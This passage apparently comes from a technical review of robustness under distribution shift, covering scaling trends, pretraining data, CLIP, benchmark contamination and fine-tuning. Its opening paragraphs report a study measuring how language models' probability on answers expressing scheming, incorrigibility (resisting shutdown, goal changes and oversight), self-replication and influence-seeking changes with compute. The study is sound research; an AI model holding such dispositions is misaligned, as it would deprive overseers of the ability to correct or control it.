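- Incorrigibility covers resisting shutdown, changes of goal and human oversight.

As compute increased, the models assigned more probability to the matching answers for self-improvement, influence and self-replication. For scheming and incorrigibility, the probability stayed flat or fell. The steepest fall, for incorrigibility on Nemotron-CC, was 0.39 percentage points for each tenfold increase in compute, which totals less than one point over the whole range.

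Held and colleagues conclude that scale increases risks tied to capability and influence, but not adversarial risks. Their measurements support a narrower claim, because they only cover the probabilities that small text predictors, not trained to act as assistants, give to particular answers. Nothing in the test gave the models a goal to pursue or anyone to deceive. A rising line shows that larger models gave a higher probability to answers like "yes, I would like more influence", but it doesn't show that they seek influence. Similarly, the flat line for scheming is no evidence that a large trained assistant won't scheme.

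The split also depends on how the items are sorted. A model's desire to become more intelligent against its creators' wishes counts as self-improvement, though it could as easily count as incorrigibility. Acquiring power counts as influence, but acquiring it discreetly counts as scheming. The items also record which trait an answer matches, not whether a moral judgment is right, so this case study cannot show whether the accuracy of such judgments holds up better in larger models.

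### A theory in which robustness grows with capacity

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, offer a mathematical reason to expect that size helps. Their theory concerns in-context use, and each task in it is a linear regression. The model sees N examples, each a list of d numbers x with an answer y, and must predict the answer for a new x. The true answer is a weighted sum of the numbers plus noise, and the weights differ from task to task. A shift moves the distribution of those weights, and ρ (a Wasserstein distance) measures how far. The result is a bound on the worst average error that any shift of size ρ can cause:

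worst-case error ≤ ordinary error + C₁ρ√(d/m) + C₂ρ²/√N + a remainder of order 1/N

C₁ and C₂ are constants. Capacity is m, the width of each attention head, a part of a transformer that relates words to one another. To keep the first penalty below a tolerable extra error ε, the shift ρ must be less than ε√m / (C₁√d). The tolerable shift therefore grows with the square root of m, so heads four times as wide would allow a shift twice as large.

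But the second penalty doesn't depend on m, so it reaches ε at ρ² = ε√N / C₂ however wide the heads are. Unless the prompt also contains more examples, widening the heads eventually stops increasing the shift that the bound guarantees, and the square-root law applies only until then.

The idealised assumptions are strong. The model has a single layer of linear attention, without the softmax step or further blocks of a real transformer. Inputs, noise and task weights all follow normal distributions, and training has found the best possible solution. That solution is ridge regression, a standard method of fitting a line, whose formula doesn't involve m either. Head width enters through an assumption about how a model's sensitivity to task changes shrinks as its heads widen. Zhang and colleagues checked the key derivations with the proof assistant Lean, so the conclusion follows from the premises.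 They say the equivalence with ridge regression is the step most likely to fail in real language models.

In simulations that broke some of the assumptions, the tolerable shift grew as m to the power 0.45, close to the predicted 0.5. In a looser test on real models, Zhang and colleagues gave 21 models of 0.1 to 7 billion parameters a few labelled examples, flipped some of the labels, and recorded the largest share of flipped labels at which accuracy stayed above 70%. For instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models with eight examples, this share rose from 0.44 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.51 at 1.5 billion and 0.59 at 3 billion. But with four examples, the share was slightly higher for the 3-billion model than for the 7-billion one (0.60 versus 0.57). In another family, it was higher for a model with 590 million parameters than for one with 1.3 billion.

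Flipped labels are an artificial shift, and this score is hard to interpret as a measure of robustness. A model that is less than 70% accurate when given clean examples scores near zero almost by definition, and across all 21 models the score had a correlation of 0.90 with clean accuracy. A model that stays accurate when more than half of its examples are wrong must be relying on its own prior idea of the task instead of the examples. This is useful when the examples are corrupt but a fault when the user wants an unusual rule.

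### Prompts that change with time, users and place

Real-world distribution shift often comes from the passage of time. *Mind the Gap* (2021), an early test of whether size protects a model from going out of date, compares models of 287 and 448 million parameters trained on older news and tested on later news. The larger model predicted the text better throughout, by about 5.5%, but both got worse at the same rate. By the end of 2019, a smaller model with up-to-date training beat the larger one, whose training text was two years old. The models were tiny and differed only modestly in size, so the result doesn't settle the question for current systems. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) reports that models still generalise better between neighbouring years than between distant ones, and that the loss is larger going from past to future than the reverse.

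The closest evidence for chatbots comes from Seegmiller and Preum. Models fine-tuned on prompts unlike the test prompts lost 73% of comparisons overall against copies fine-tuned on matching prompts, but the rate varied widely with the kind of shift. When the test prompts came from a later period, the mismatched model lost about 44% of comparisons, won 37% and tied the rest. When they came from a different group of users or a different place, it lost about 88% and won only 1 or 2%.

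The size of the shift does not explain this. Seegmiller and Preum measured the similarity of two sets of prompts with MAUVE, a score close to 1 for similar texts. Random samples of prompts scored 0.96 against each other, different user groups 0.61, different periods 0.54 and different places 0.05. By that measure user groups differed less than periods, yet the loss rate was twice as high for user groups. The design of the tests may be part of the reason. In the tests over time, the better-matched model's training period included all the months that the other model was trained on, so their training data had much more in common.

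The experiment included one comparison of sizes within a family:

| Kind of shift | Loss rate, Qwen2.5 7B | Loss rate, Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|
| Later period | 44.1% | 45.1% |
| Different user group | 87.8% | 89.2% |
| Different place | 88.5% | 88.3% |

Doubling the number of parameters did not reduce the advantage of training on matching data. The table compares each model only with a copy of the same size, so it does not show whether the 14-billion-parameter model gave better answers than the 7-billion one. The larger model could be better overall and still need training on the right users' prompts just as much.

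### Evidence from newer models

In tests of newer models, whether the larger model loses less depends heavily on the shift and the measure. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) compares two sizes of Qwen3 at choosing the right option from a list. The table gives each model's accuracy before and after a shift, and the share of its original odds of a correct answer that it kept.

| Change | 0.6 billion parameters | Odds kept | 4 billion parameters | Odds kept |
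|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over several shifts | 73.3% → 57.5% | 0.49 | 91.1% → about 80% | 0.39 |
| A wrong option that nearly duplicates another | 73.3% → 59.3% | 0.53 | 91.1% → 89.7% | 0.85 |

The larger model had a smaller gap on average, about 11 points against 16, but its odds of a correct answer fell by a larger proportion. The smaller gap is therefore weak evidence that the model is more robust than its accuracy would predict. With the near-duplicate option, the larger model did much better on both measures. However, that test alters existing questions and is not a natural shift, and the two models may have differed in training as well as size.

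Some of the better evidence that larger models are more robust comes from search systems. *On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) fits a smooth curve in which OOD robustness rises with parameter count, on both Chinese and English benchmarks. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* (2026) tests Qwen3 search models against deliberate attacks. On one dataset, attacks succeeded 25.1% of the time against the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 11.0% against the 8-billion-parameter model. On another, the 4-billion-parameter model did slightly better than the 8-billion-parameter one.

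Whether larger models lose less accuracy on altered mathematics problems depends on the model family. *MGSM-Pro* (2026) changes the names and numbers in school-level problems in nine languages. The relative drop in accuracy grew with size among Google's Gemma 3 models but shrank with size among OpenAI's open GPT-OSS models. This suggests that something in the training recipes matters more than the number of parameters. Factors other than size also mattered in *aiXamine* (2026), which measures accuracy on restyled and perturbed text. Qwen3.5 rose from 82.4% at 4 billion parameters to 86.9% at 122 billion, but Phi-4, which is much smaller than the larger Qwen model, reached 87.3%.

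A larger model's lead can widen under a shift even if the model has no effective robustness. On the invented trend, neither the 90% model nor the 80% model has any, yet the gap between them grows from 10 points to 16 under the shift. *From Small to Large* (2026) compares a smaller and a larger model from each of six providers on medical questions. The larger model led by 8.7 points on average with multiple-choice answers, and by 13.4 when the answer choices were removed. That wider lead is not enough to show that larger models cope better with an unfamiliar format.

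Developers rarely disclose the size of the strongest commercial models, so outsiders can test whether these models are robust but not whether size made them so. In *Brittlebench* (2026), typos and similar edits still lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by about as many points as they lowered open models' scores, although it was more accurate overall. A drop on new questions may also reflect inflated scores on the old ones. *VeRA* (2026) generates new versions of benchmark problems and tests 16 models on them. Average accuracy fell by 14.2 points on the widely circulated AIME 2024 mathematics competition but by only about one point on a control set that went through the same process, apparently because the models had become familiar with the competition's problems.

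*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested a shift closer to those that occur naturally in real work. AI agents had to rerun the code behind published research and report the results. The familiar set had 39 tasks from computer science, medicine and social science, and the new set had 19, mostly from engineering, physics and economics. The table shows the results for OpenAI models run in the same software at the same effort setting.

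| Model | Familiar fields | Mostly new fields |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.6% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 87.2% | 94.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.9% | 100% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 97.4% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.9% | 89.5% |

Across all twelve configurations, accuracy averaged 94.0% on the familiar set and 90.8% on the new one. High accuracy carried over to new fields with little loss, but the test is too small to rank the models by robustness. Each task in the new set counts for more than five percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval for a score of 89.5% runs from 69% to 97%. Nadgir and colleagues also removed five faulty tasks from the new set after examining the agents' failures, which are more likely to reveal faults that lower scores than faults that raise them. The familiar set is familiar mainly to the people who built and tuned agents on earlier versions of the benchmark. Whether physics code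 is out of distribution for GPT-5.4 depends on its training data, which OpenAI has not published.

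## The part played by pretraining data

Larger models often follow the same trend as smaller models of the same family, but changing the pretraining data may shift the trend itself. Two earlier results hint at this. Taori and colleagues' image classifiers stayed on one line when their training set shrank, and the gaps between dialects barely changed when a small model was trained on more text from the same source. A direct test has to vary the data separately from the other parts of training and compare the effects.

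### Loss-to-loss scaling

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, ran this test on language models. They studied loss-to-loss scaling, the relation between a model's loss on one dataset and its loss on another. Each model is a point on a graph, with its loss on general text along the bottom and its loss on a set of test questions up the side. The points form a curve, much like the baseline trend but with losses in place of accuracies:

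L_y ≈ K(L_x − E_x)^κ + E_y

L_x is the loss on general text, and L_y is the loss on the test. E_x and E_y are the lowest losses a model could reach with unlimited size and unlimited data of the same kind, and K and κ set the shape of the curve. If E_x and E_y are zero, one loss is proportional to a power of the other, as with the STEM and humanities losses above.

The researchers used more than 6,000 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. They varied six things:

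- The pretraining text was FineWeb-Edu (web pages selected for educational content), C4 (a general collection of web pages) or a version of The Pile, a mixture of many sources, without its copyrighted parts.
- The architecture was Llama, a transformer, or Mamba, which reads text in order and carries forward a summary of fixed size.
- The tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, had a vocabulary of about 50,000 or 128,000 tokens.
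- The models they trained themselves had 59 to 420 million parameters, and the published models they added had up to 20 billion.
- The context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once, ranged from 1,024 to 3,076 tokens.
- The optimizer settings included the learning rate, its schedule and the weight decay, which keeps weights from growing large.

For each change they fitted a new curve and measured the area between it and the original, over losses from 0 to 2 bits per byte (a unit that allows comparison between tokenizers). The area was 0.22 for the change of data, 0.01 for the change of tokenizer, and 0.02 for each of the other four changes. Dividing by the width of the interval gives the average distance between the curves, which was 0.11 bits per byte for the change of data and no more than about 0.01 for any other change.

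A comparison of models after about 8 billion tokens of training makes the difference concrete. All six have about 420 million parameters. The first column of losses averages five collections of general text, and the second averages five tests. (These losses are on a different scale from bits per byte.)

| Training text | Architecture | Loss on general text | Loss on test answers |
|---|---|---|---|
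| FineWeb-Edu | Mamba | 3.63 | 3.88 |
| FineWeb-Edu | Llama | 3.58 | 4.04 |
| C4 | Mamba | 3.61 | 4.75 |
| C4 | Llama | 3.58 | 4.78 |
| The Pile | Mamba | 3.41 | 4.70 |
| The Pile | Llama | 3.41 | 4.68 |

The Llama model trained on FineWeb-Edu predicts general text as well as the one trained on C4, but its test loss is 0.74 lower. By comparison, swapping Llama for Mamba changes the test loss by at most 0.16. The advantage of FineWeb-Edu comes entirely from school and exam questions. On two tests of everyday common sense, the C4 models did slightly better. So even when models predict general text equally well, the choice of pretraining data can improve results on one kind of test and worsen them on another.

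The test loss is computed only on the correct answer to each question, and it can fall while accuracy stays at the level of guessing, as happened with Mamba on one science exam. The study also had no paired ID and OOD test sets, so it measured something related to effective robustness, not effective robustness itself. Its evidence on size comes mainly from very small models.

### How general the rule is

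Later work mostly agrees. *Relative Generalization Invariance of LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that a new optimizer or architecture raises or lowers the loss on all tokens by about the same amount, while a new data source can change which tokens are relatively hard. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on the rule and illustrates it with small models trained on FineWeb-Edu. Models with the same loss had similar scores on six tests, even when the researchers chose the architecture at random. But some changes to the data don't move the curve. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026), models trained with several different strategies for expanding a training set all fell on a single curve.

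Pretraining loss does not always predict how well a model does on later tasks. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) found that larger models did better on these tasks than smaller ones with the same pretraining loss. In *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026), a model with 64 wide layers had a clearly lower training loss than one with 256 narrow layers after the same 250 billion tokens, but did slightly worse on other tasks. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) describes models that differed only in weight decay and had similar pretraining losses, but performed differently once fine-tuned.

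These studies measured task performance, which tracks loss less closely than one loss tracks another. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing results and found that task performance closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases. The claim that pretraining data determines the curve is therefore a good first approximation for loss, but it has less support for accuracy.

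### CLIP's apparent robustness

If data sets the trend, very broad data might lift a model well above the trend for narrower data. The best-known example is CLIP, OpenAI's image model, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). CLIP learned to match 400 million web images with their captions. To classify a new picture, it compares the picture with a short description of each category, such as "a photo of a payphone", and picks the closest, so it needs no fine-tuning on ImageNet.

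Zero-shot CLIP shrank the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under natural shifts by up to 75%. On ImageNetV2, most ImageNet models lose about 12 points, while CLIP loses about 6. Taori and colleagues had found that extra data gained at most around 2 points on that test set.

CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once, so Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes of its robustness. Earlier experiments with reduced training sets, including those of Taori and colleagues, had already ruled out one of the five, the size of the training set. The other four were the mix of images, the use of captions in training, the use of written descriptions at test time, and the contrastive loss, which rewards matching each picture to its own caption.

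To isolate the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet pictures. They then trained models on these pictures with either the captions or the usual category labels. The caption-trained models roughly followed the ordinary ImageNet trend. In the reverse experiment, they took 15 million captioned Flickr pictures from the YFCC collection and replaced the captions with category labels wherever a caption contained a category's name. A model trained on these labels without any language component performed about as well as CLIP trained on the same collection. They concluded that the more diverse mix of images caused nearly all of the robustness. Captions helped only indirectly, by making it possible to train on pictures that nobody had sorted into categories.

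### Accuracy on the plane

All these comparisons measured in-distribution accuracy on ImageNet, even for models that had never trained on it. Shi, Carlini and colleagues showed in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023) that this choice can make models look more robust than they are.

For example, suppose some models learn from film reviews and others from product reviews, and a researcher tests them all on hotel reviews. Suppose also that every model follows the invented trend from earlier, which subtracts 0.8 from the logit whenever a model is tested on a different kind of review from the one it learned from.

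| Model | Film reviews | Product reviews | Hotel reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker film-trained model | 80% | 64% | 64% |
| Stronger film-trained model | 90% | 80% | 80% |
| Product-trained model | 80% | 90% | 80% |

A researcher who uses film reviews as the ID test will compare the product-trained model with the weaker film-trained one, since both score 80% on films. The product-trained model looks unusually robust because it scores 16 points higher on hotels. With product reviews as the ID test, the stronger film-trained model looks unusually robust instead. It scores 16 points higher on hotels than the 64% expected of a product-trained model that scored 80% on products. Each kind of model looks robust when the ID test comes from the other's training source, because its score on that test understates its ability.

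The solution is to predict hotel accuracy from both scores:

logit(hotel) = ½ logit(film) + ½ logit(product) − 0.4

This equation gives the right hotel accuracy for all three models, so none has any effective robustness. Each model has two ID accuracies and one OOD accuracy, so it can be plotted as a point in three dimensions. The equation describes a plane in that space, hence the phrase "accuracy on the plane". With real data, researchers estimate the two weights and the constant from many models.

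Shi and colleagues found the same reversal in real models. Models trained on YFCC appeared more robust on ImageNetV2 than models trained on ImageNet when ImageNet was the in-distribution test, but the ImageNet models mostly appeared more robust when that test was drawn from YFCC instead.

They then compared models trained on ImageNet, on 15 million captioned web images from the LAION collection, and on mixtures of the two. For ImageNet-R, the set of artistic renditions, ImageNet accuracy alone explained 22% of the variation in OOD accuracy across 107 models. Adding accuracy on a LAION test set raised this to 98%. Averaged over four OOD test sets, effective robustness fell from 5.96 points to 0.00 for the LAION models and from 2.59 to 0.77 for the YFCC models.

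The method also worked fairly well on published models that were not used to fit the plane. On ImageNet-R, CLIP models trained on LAION were 39.8 points above the single-test trend but only 7.5 above the plane. On a set of black-and-white sketches, they were 38.9 points above the trend but 1.3 below the plane. The plane therefore accounted for most of their apparent robustness, though the 7.5 points left on ImageNet-R are still substantial.

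For classifying sketches, a LAION model is still a better choice than an ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy. The plane changes the explanation for this advantage, which can now be predicted from how well the model handles web images. But web images include drawings, so a LAION test set probably does too, and adjusting for accuracy on it may remove some of the ability being measured. To find out whether CLIP can recognise drawings without having learned from them, researchers have to remove drawings from its training data.

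The same caution applies to *LLMs on the Line*, which compares models trained on different text, with their loss on FineWeb-Edu on the horizontal axis. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also tried C4 on that axis and again found separate curves. This doesn't remove the need for caution, because the two kinds of model in the review example also have separate trends whichever ID test is used, yet they lie on one plane.

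### Removing the overlap

Two experiments removed overlapping images and retrained CLIP, with very different results. The first, *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023), started with about 200 million LAION images plus the ImageNet training set. For each test sketch, it removed every web image that resembled the sketch more closely than any ImageNet training image did, 8.3 million images in all. Accuracy on the sketches fell from 50.2% to 44.8%, but the ImageNet trend predicted only about 14% for a model with the same ImageNet accuracy, so close lookalikes explained little of CLIP's advantage.

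That procedure might remove a sketch of a dog but leave sketches of cats and horses. A model could learn from those how sketches represent animals, then combine this with what it learned about dogs from photographs. In the second experiment, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) tried to remove all renditions, including drawings, paintings and clip art. They labelled thousands of images by hand, trained a classifier to separate photographs from renditions, and used it to select 57 million photographs. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which mixed photographs and renditions. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned sets for three CLIP models, each trained on 57 million images.

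| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |

Without renditions in training, accuracy on renditions fell by more than half, while accuracy on photographs rose slightly. The proportional loss was about the same for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images, so adding photographs did not close the gap. The classifier also showed that at least 6.4% of the images (around 12 million) in a training set from the 2023 experiment were still renditions. The two results are therefore compatible. CLIP needs many training images in the same style as the test images, but they don't have to be near-copies.

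The photograph-only model kept some robustness. It still recognised some renditions, and on new sets of photographs it had as much effective robustness as CLIP trained on the full mixture. The result on new photographs is open to Shi and colleagues' objection, though, because it uses ImageNet as the only ID test. Models trained on more photographs also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on them.

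Tests of corrupted images have the same problem. According to *LAION-C* (2025), blur and compression artefacts are so common on the web that most of the older corruption tests are no longer OOD for models trained on web data. The paper introduces six distortions designed to be unfamiliar even to those models. On these, the best models matched or beat the best human observers. The distortions are synthetic, but the result is evidence that web-trained models can handle more than what they have already seen.

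### What overlap means for language models

Language models have the same problem, but it is harder to measure. Product reviews are OOD for a classifier fine-tuned on film reviews, but perhaps not for the pretrained model it was built from. If accuracy drops only slightly on product reviews, the model may have learned something about sentiment that applies to unfamiliar text, or it may have seen similar text in pretraining. Either explanation could account for RoBERTa's advantage over BERT in the 2020 comparison, because RoBERTa's pretraining data were both larger and more varied.

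The reason for a good out-of-distribution (OOD) score matters when people use the score as evidence that a model will cope with cases unlike anything on the web. A company classifying toaster reviews can mostly ignore the reason, because broad coverage is useful either way.

Developers usually look for overlap by searching the training data for strings of words from the test. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, showed how much this misses. They studied Olmo 3, a language model with public training data, and searched for semantic duplicates, which are training items that differ in wording from a test question but teach a model enough to solve it. The search covered 1% of the pretraining text and all of the later training data, and a language model judged the closest matches.

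The researchers found semantic duplicates for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming exercises, and for 76% of problems from the CodeForces programming contests. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. Only about 4 items in 10,000 in the data were duplicates, but when the researchers mixed in artificial duplicates of half of MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles, at that rate, accuracy on the other half rose by 10 to 11 points.

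That other half had no duplicates in the added data, so the models had become better at MuSR-style puzzles in general rather than memorising its answers. When Olmo 3 trained more heavily on such duplicates, its accuracy rose by about 20 points on MuSR but stayed flat on a related set of detective puzzles. The detective puzzles were a weak test of transfer, however, because Olmo 3 scored near chance on them throughout. Training on the most similar items that were not duplicates barely helped. A test can therefore become partly in-distribution even if none of its questions appear in the training data, much as training on sketches of cats can help CLIP recognise sketches of dogs.

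This experiment added overlap, whereas the CLIP experiments removed it, and it measured benchmark scores rather than effective robustness. It shows that hidden overlap can greatly raise a language model's score, but not how much of any particular model's OOD accuracy depends on it. Shi and colleagues' method could help measure this, but it requires an ID test set for each training source, and the developers of most commercial models keep their sources private.

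## Fine-tuning and the apparent ceiling on effective robustness

Broad pretraining can put a model well above the baseline trend. But people who want such a model for one task usually fine-tune it, and in most experiments fine-tuning removes some or all of the model's effective robustness.

### How effective robustness rises and falls

Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021), in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, followed this process in image classifiers. They fine-tuned pretrained models on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet and tested them after every pass through the training data. Their main OOD tests were CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, the new versions of those test sets that Recht and colleagues had built. From ordinary, fully trained models they fitted this trend:

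logit(ImageNetV2 accuracy) = 0.92 × logit(ImageNet accuracy) − 0.49

The table applies the real trend to an invented fine-tuning run that follows the pattern they found.

| Stage | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | OOD accuracy predicted by the trend | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 60% | 51% | 47% | +4 points |
| Peak | 70% | 63% | 57% | +6 points |
| Late | 80% | 71% | 69% | +2 points |
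| End | 85% | 75% | 75% | 0 |

When fine-tuning starts, before the first row, the model's last layer has random weights, so its accuracy on both tests is at chance. But its earlier layers already hold features learned from pictures far more varied than the fine-tuning set. In the first passes, the model probably learns mostly which features go with which label. Many of these features also work on the new pictures, so OOD accuracy climbs faster than the trend predicts. Later passes raise ID accuracy more than OOD accuracy, presumably because the model learns cues specific to the fine-tuning set.

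OOD accuracy in the table never falls, but it rises more slowly than the trend, so the model loses effective robustness. Training this model to the end still makes sense for someone who cares only about accuracy on the new pictures.

Models that started from random weights had no significant effective robustness at any stage, so partial training alone does not explain the peak. Pretrained models lost their effective robustness on both ImageNetV2 and CIFAR-10.1 by the end of fine-tuning. One of these models kept some on ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions, and on ObjectNet, which shows objects in varied scenes. Andreassen and colleagues could not explain the difference.

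Forgetting what the model learned in pretraining can't be the main cause of the decline, at least in these models. Effective robustness also vanished when the researchers trained only the last layer, which leaves the pretrained features intact. They also tried a replay buffer, which mixes pretraining images into the fine-tuning data. By the time a network pretrained on ImageNet reached 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, its ImageNet accuracy had fallen from 69% to 39% without the buffer, but only to 63% with it. The network had no more effective robustness with the buffer than without it.

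Andreassen and colleagues tried other remedies, which also failed. Fine-tuning with the label set from pretraining made no significant difference. Training on only the 5,000 hardest CIFAR-10 images gave higher effective robustness than training on 5,000 random ones, but lower final accuracy. Starting with all the images and gradually removing the easy ones did not change effective robustness.

Larger networks reached a higher peak in effective robustness during fine-tuning, except that the smallest network did unusually well with the smallest pretraining set. On ImageNetV2, the gain from size was gone by the end of fine-tuning. Pretraining on more images from a Google collection also raised the peak, up to about 32 million images, as did pretraining on more varied collections. An extra round of fine-tuning on ordinary ImageNet before the final task lowered the peak by about one point.

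Models at their peak effective robustness also correctly label some images that ordinary models get wrong. For 4.8% of the ImageNet test images, none of the ordinary models in the comparison gave the correct label. The most accurate of the effectively robust models labelled 10% of these correctly (237 images, or about 0.5% of the whole test set), and zero-shot CLIP labelled about 8%. Andreassen and colleagues inspected all 237 images and saw no pattern. They suspect that varied pretraining changes which images are difficult for a model, which would make such models useful to combine with ordinary ones.

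### The same pattern in question answering

Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) looked for effective robustness in more than 350 language models, with 11 million to 175 billion parameters, in *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*. Their ID test was SQuAD, a large set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. Their OOD score was the average F1 on 15 other question-answering sets, whose material ranged from English exams to medical articles.

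Most of the models learned the task from SQuAD in one of several ways. Some received a new output layer that marks where the answer begins and ends in the passage. Others learned to write out the answer with their existing layers, which the paper calls prompt fine-tuning. The baseline trend comes from the fully fine-tuned models.

| How the model was adapted | Position relative to the trend |
|---|---|
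| New output layer, all of SQuAD | On it |
| New output layer, 16 to 1,024 examples | Close to it |
| Prompt fine-tuning, all of SQuAD | Above it |
| Prompt fine-tuning, 16 to 1,024 examples | Above all other methods that change the weights |
| Zero-shot or in-context use | Well above it |

Among models prompt fine-tuned on a few examples, two GPT models with more than a billion parameters were the most robust. As the number of examples rose from 16 to 1,024, the GPT models improved on SQuAD but lost effective robustness. This resembles the later part of the image models' curve, except that the GPT models received more examples rather than more passes over the training data.

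The best fine-tuned model scored more than 10 points higher on SQuAD than the best in-context model, but about the same on the other 15 test sets, so its lead is useful mainly for questions about Wikipedia. The two models differ in more than their use of SQuAD, though, so the comparison does not show how fine-tuning would have changed the in-context model.

Awadalla and colleagues found no noticeable difference in effective robustness between full fine-tuning and methods that train a small set of weights and freeze the rest (LoRA and various kinds of adapter), although freezing most weights might be expected to preserve robustness. RXF and FreeLB, two training methods meant to increase robustness, had no noticeable effect either. Architecture made no difference among models with the new output layer, and size was not strongly correlated with effective robustness in fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2.

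Some of the advantage of zero-shot models may come from using SQuAD as the only in-distribution test, since they had no special training on it. Shi and colleagues found the same problem in comparisons of image models. This problem affects the size of the reported effective robustness, but not the finding that a 10-point lead on SQuAD disappeared on other questions.

Results on some of the 15 sets also differ from the average. On SearchQA, which pairs quiz questions with search results, most zero-shot and in-context models had no extra robustness, and the only exceptions were GPT-J and the 175-billion-parameter OPT. On DROP, a set of Wikipedia questions that often require arithmetic, fine-tuned models improved quickly once they passed about 70 points on SQuAD. On new questions about Wikipedia, all models scored nearly as well as on the original ones.

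*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) repeats the comparison with artificial languages, which rules out earlier exposure to the test material and lets researchers measure how far apart two languages are. Fine-tuning worked better than in-context learning on the language the model had learned. The two methods did about equally well on five increasingly different languages, and both succeeded only on the one closest to the learned language. This agrees with the SQuAD result that fine-tuning's lead does not carry over to shifted data, but it does not suggest that in-context learning works better under a large shift.

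### What the ceiling is

Together, these studies suggest a ceiling on effective robustness. Among the models tested, those with high effective robustness had only moderate ID accuracy, and the most accurate models had little or no effective robustness. The studies covered only the models and training methods of the time, and nobody has proved that a model can't have both high accuracy and high effective robustness. Accurate image models kept some effective robustness on ImageNet-R and ObjectNet.

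Effective robustness also can't exceed 100% minus the OOD accuracy that the trend predicts, because OOD accuracy can't exceed 100%. On the trend that Andreassen and colleagues fitted for CIFAR-10, a model with 90% ID accuracy could be at most 20.5 points above the line, and a model with 98% at most 5.9. Some decline in effective robustness is therefore unavoidable as accuracy nears 100%. This limit doesn't explain why effective robustness falls all the way to zero, or the results on ImageNetV2, where a model with 86% ID accuracy could still be 23 points above the trend.

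High scores both in and out of distribution are possible, since human readers achieve them. Miller and colleagues answered about 1,000 questions from each of their 2020 question-answering tests themselves, and the table compares their F1 scores with those of some of the models.

| | SQuAD | Amazon reviews | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human readers | 95.1 | 92.1 | 3.0 |
| XLNet | 95.1 | 81.7 | 13.4 |
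| XLNet-123, a variant | 94.9 | 85.7 | 9.2 |
| BERT Large | 92.7 | 80.8 | 11.9 |
| BiDAF, an older model without a transformer | 77.2 | 56.2 | 21.0 |

XLNet had caught up with human readers on SQuAD and was within 0.1 points of them on new Wikipedia questions, but it was more than 10 points behind them on Amazon reviews. XLNet was unusually fragile for a model of its accuracy, so its variant is probably a fairer comparison, but the variant was still 6.4 points behind. Human scores were also well above the models' trend on the newspaper and Reddit questions. Miller and colleagues checked whether the new test sets had different types of answer, more complex sentences or questions that needed more reasoning, but none of these differences explained much of the models' losses.

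The human readers had been reading newspapers and product reviews for most of their lives but had practised on few SQuAD questions. In that respect, they resemble a broadly pretrained model given a few examples more than a model fine-tuned on all of SQuAD. Their scores show that the questions themselves don't impose the ceiling, but they don't show that a network can exceed it by training on Wikipedia questions alone.

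Varied fine-tuning data helped at least one model. Delphi, which was trained on six question-answering datasets, scored higher on the Reddit and Amazon questions than any model trained only on SQuAD, and was well above the trend. But many other models trained on those six datasets showed little or no improvement in robustness, and all of them remained well below the human readers.

### Mixing the original and fine-tuned weights

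Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, found a simple method that recovers much of what fine-tuning loses. They fine-tune a model as usual, then average each of its weights with the same weight from before fine-tuning:

mixed weight = (1 − α) × original weight + α × fine-tuned weight

Setting α = 0 gives the original model, and α = 1 gives the fine-tuned one. They recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the shift. The next table shows their results for a large CLIP model fine-tuned on ImageNet. Its effective robustness column uses the trend that Andreassen and colleagues fitted.

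| CLIP model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 | Average of five shifted tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, zero-shot | 76.6% | 70.5% | +5.8 points | 73.4% |
| Fine-tuned | 86.2% | 76.8% | −0.1 points | 68.6% |
| Half-and-half mixture | 86.8% | 79.5% | +1.8 points | 76.9% |

Fine-tuning raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNetV2 but left the model almost exactly on the trend, with almost no effective robustness. Accuracy fell on the other four shifted tests, most on ImageNet-A, from 77.7% to 65.4%. The mixture of the original and fine-tuned models was more accurate than either one on ImageNet and on the average of the five shifted tests. On ImageNetV2, it kept about a third of the original model's effective robustness, and its in-distribution accuracy was higher than that of the ordinary fine-tuned model.

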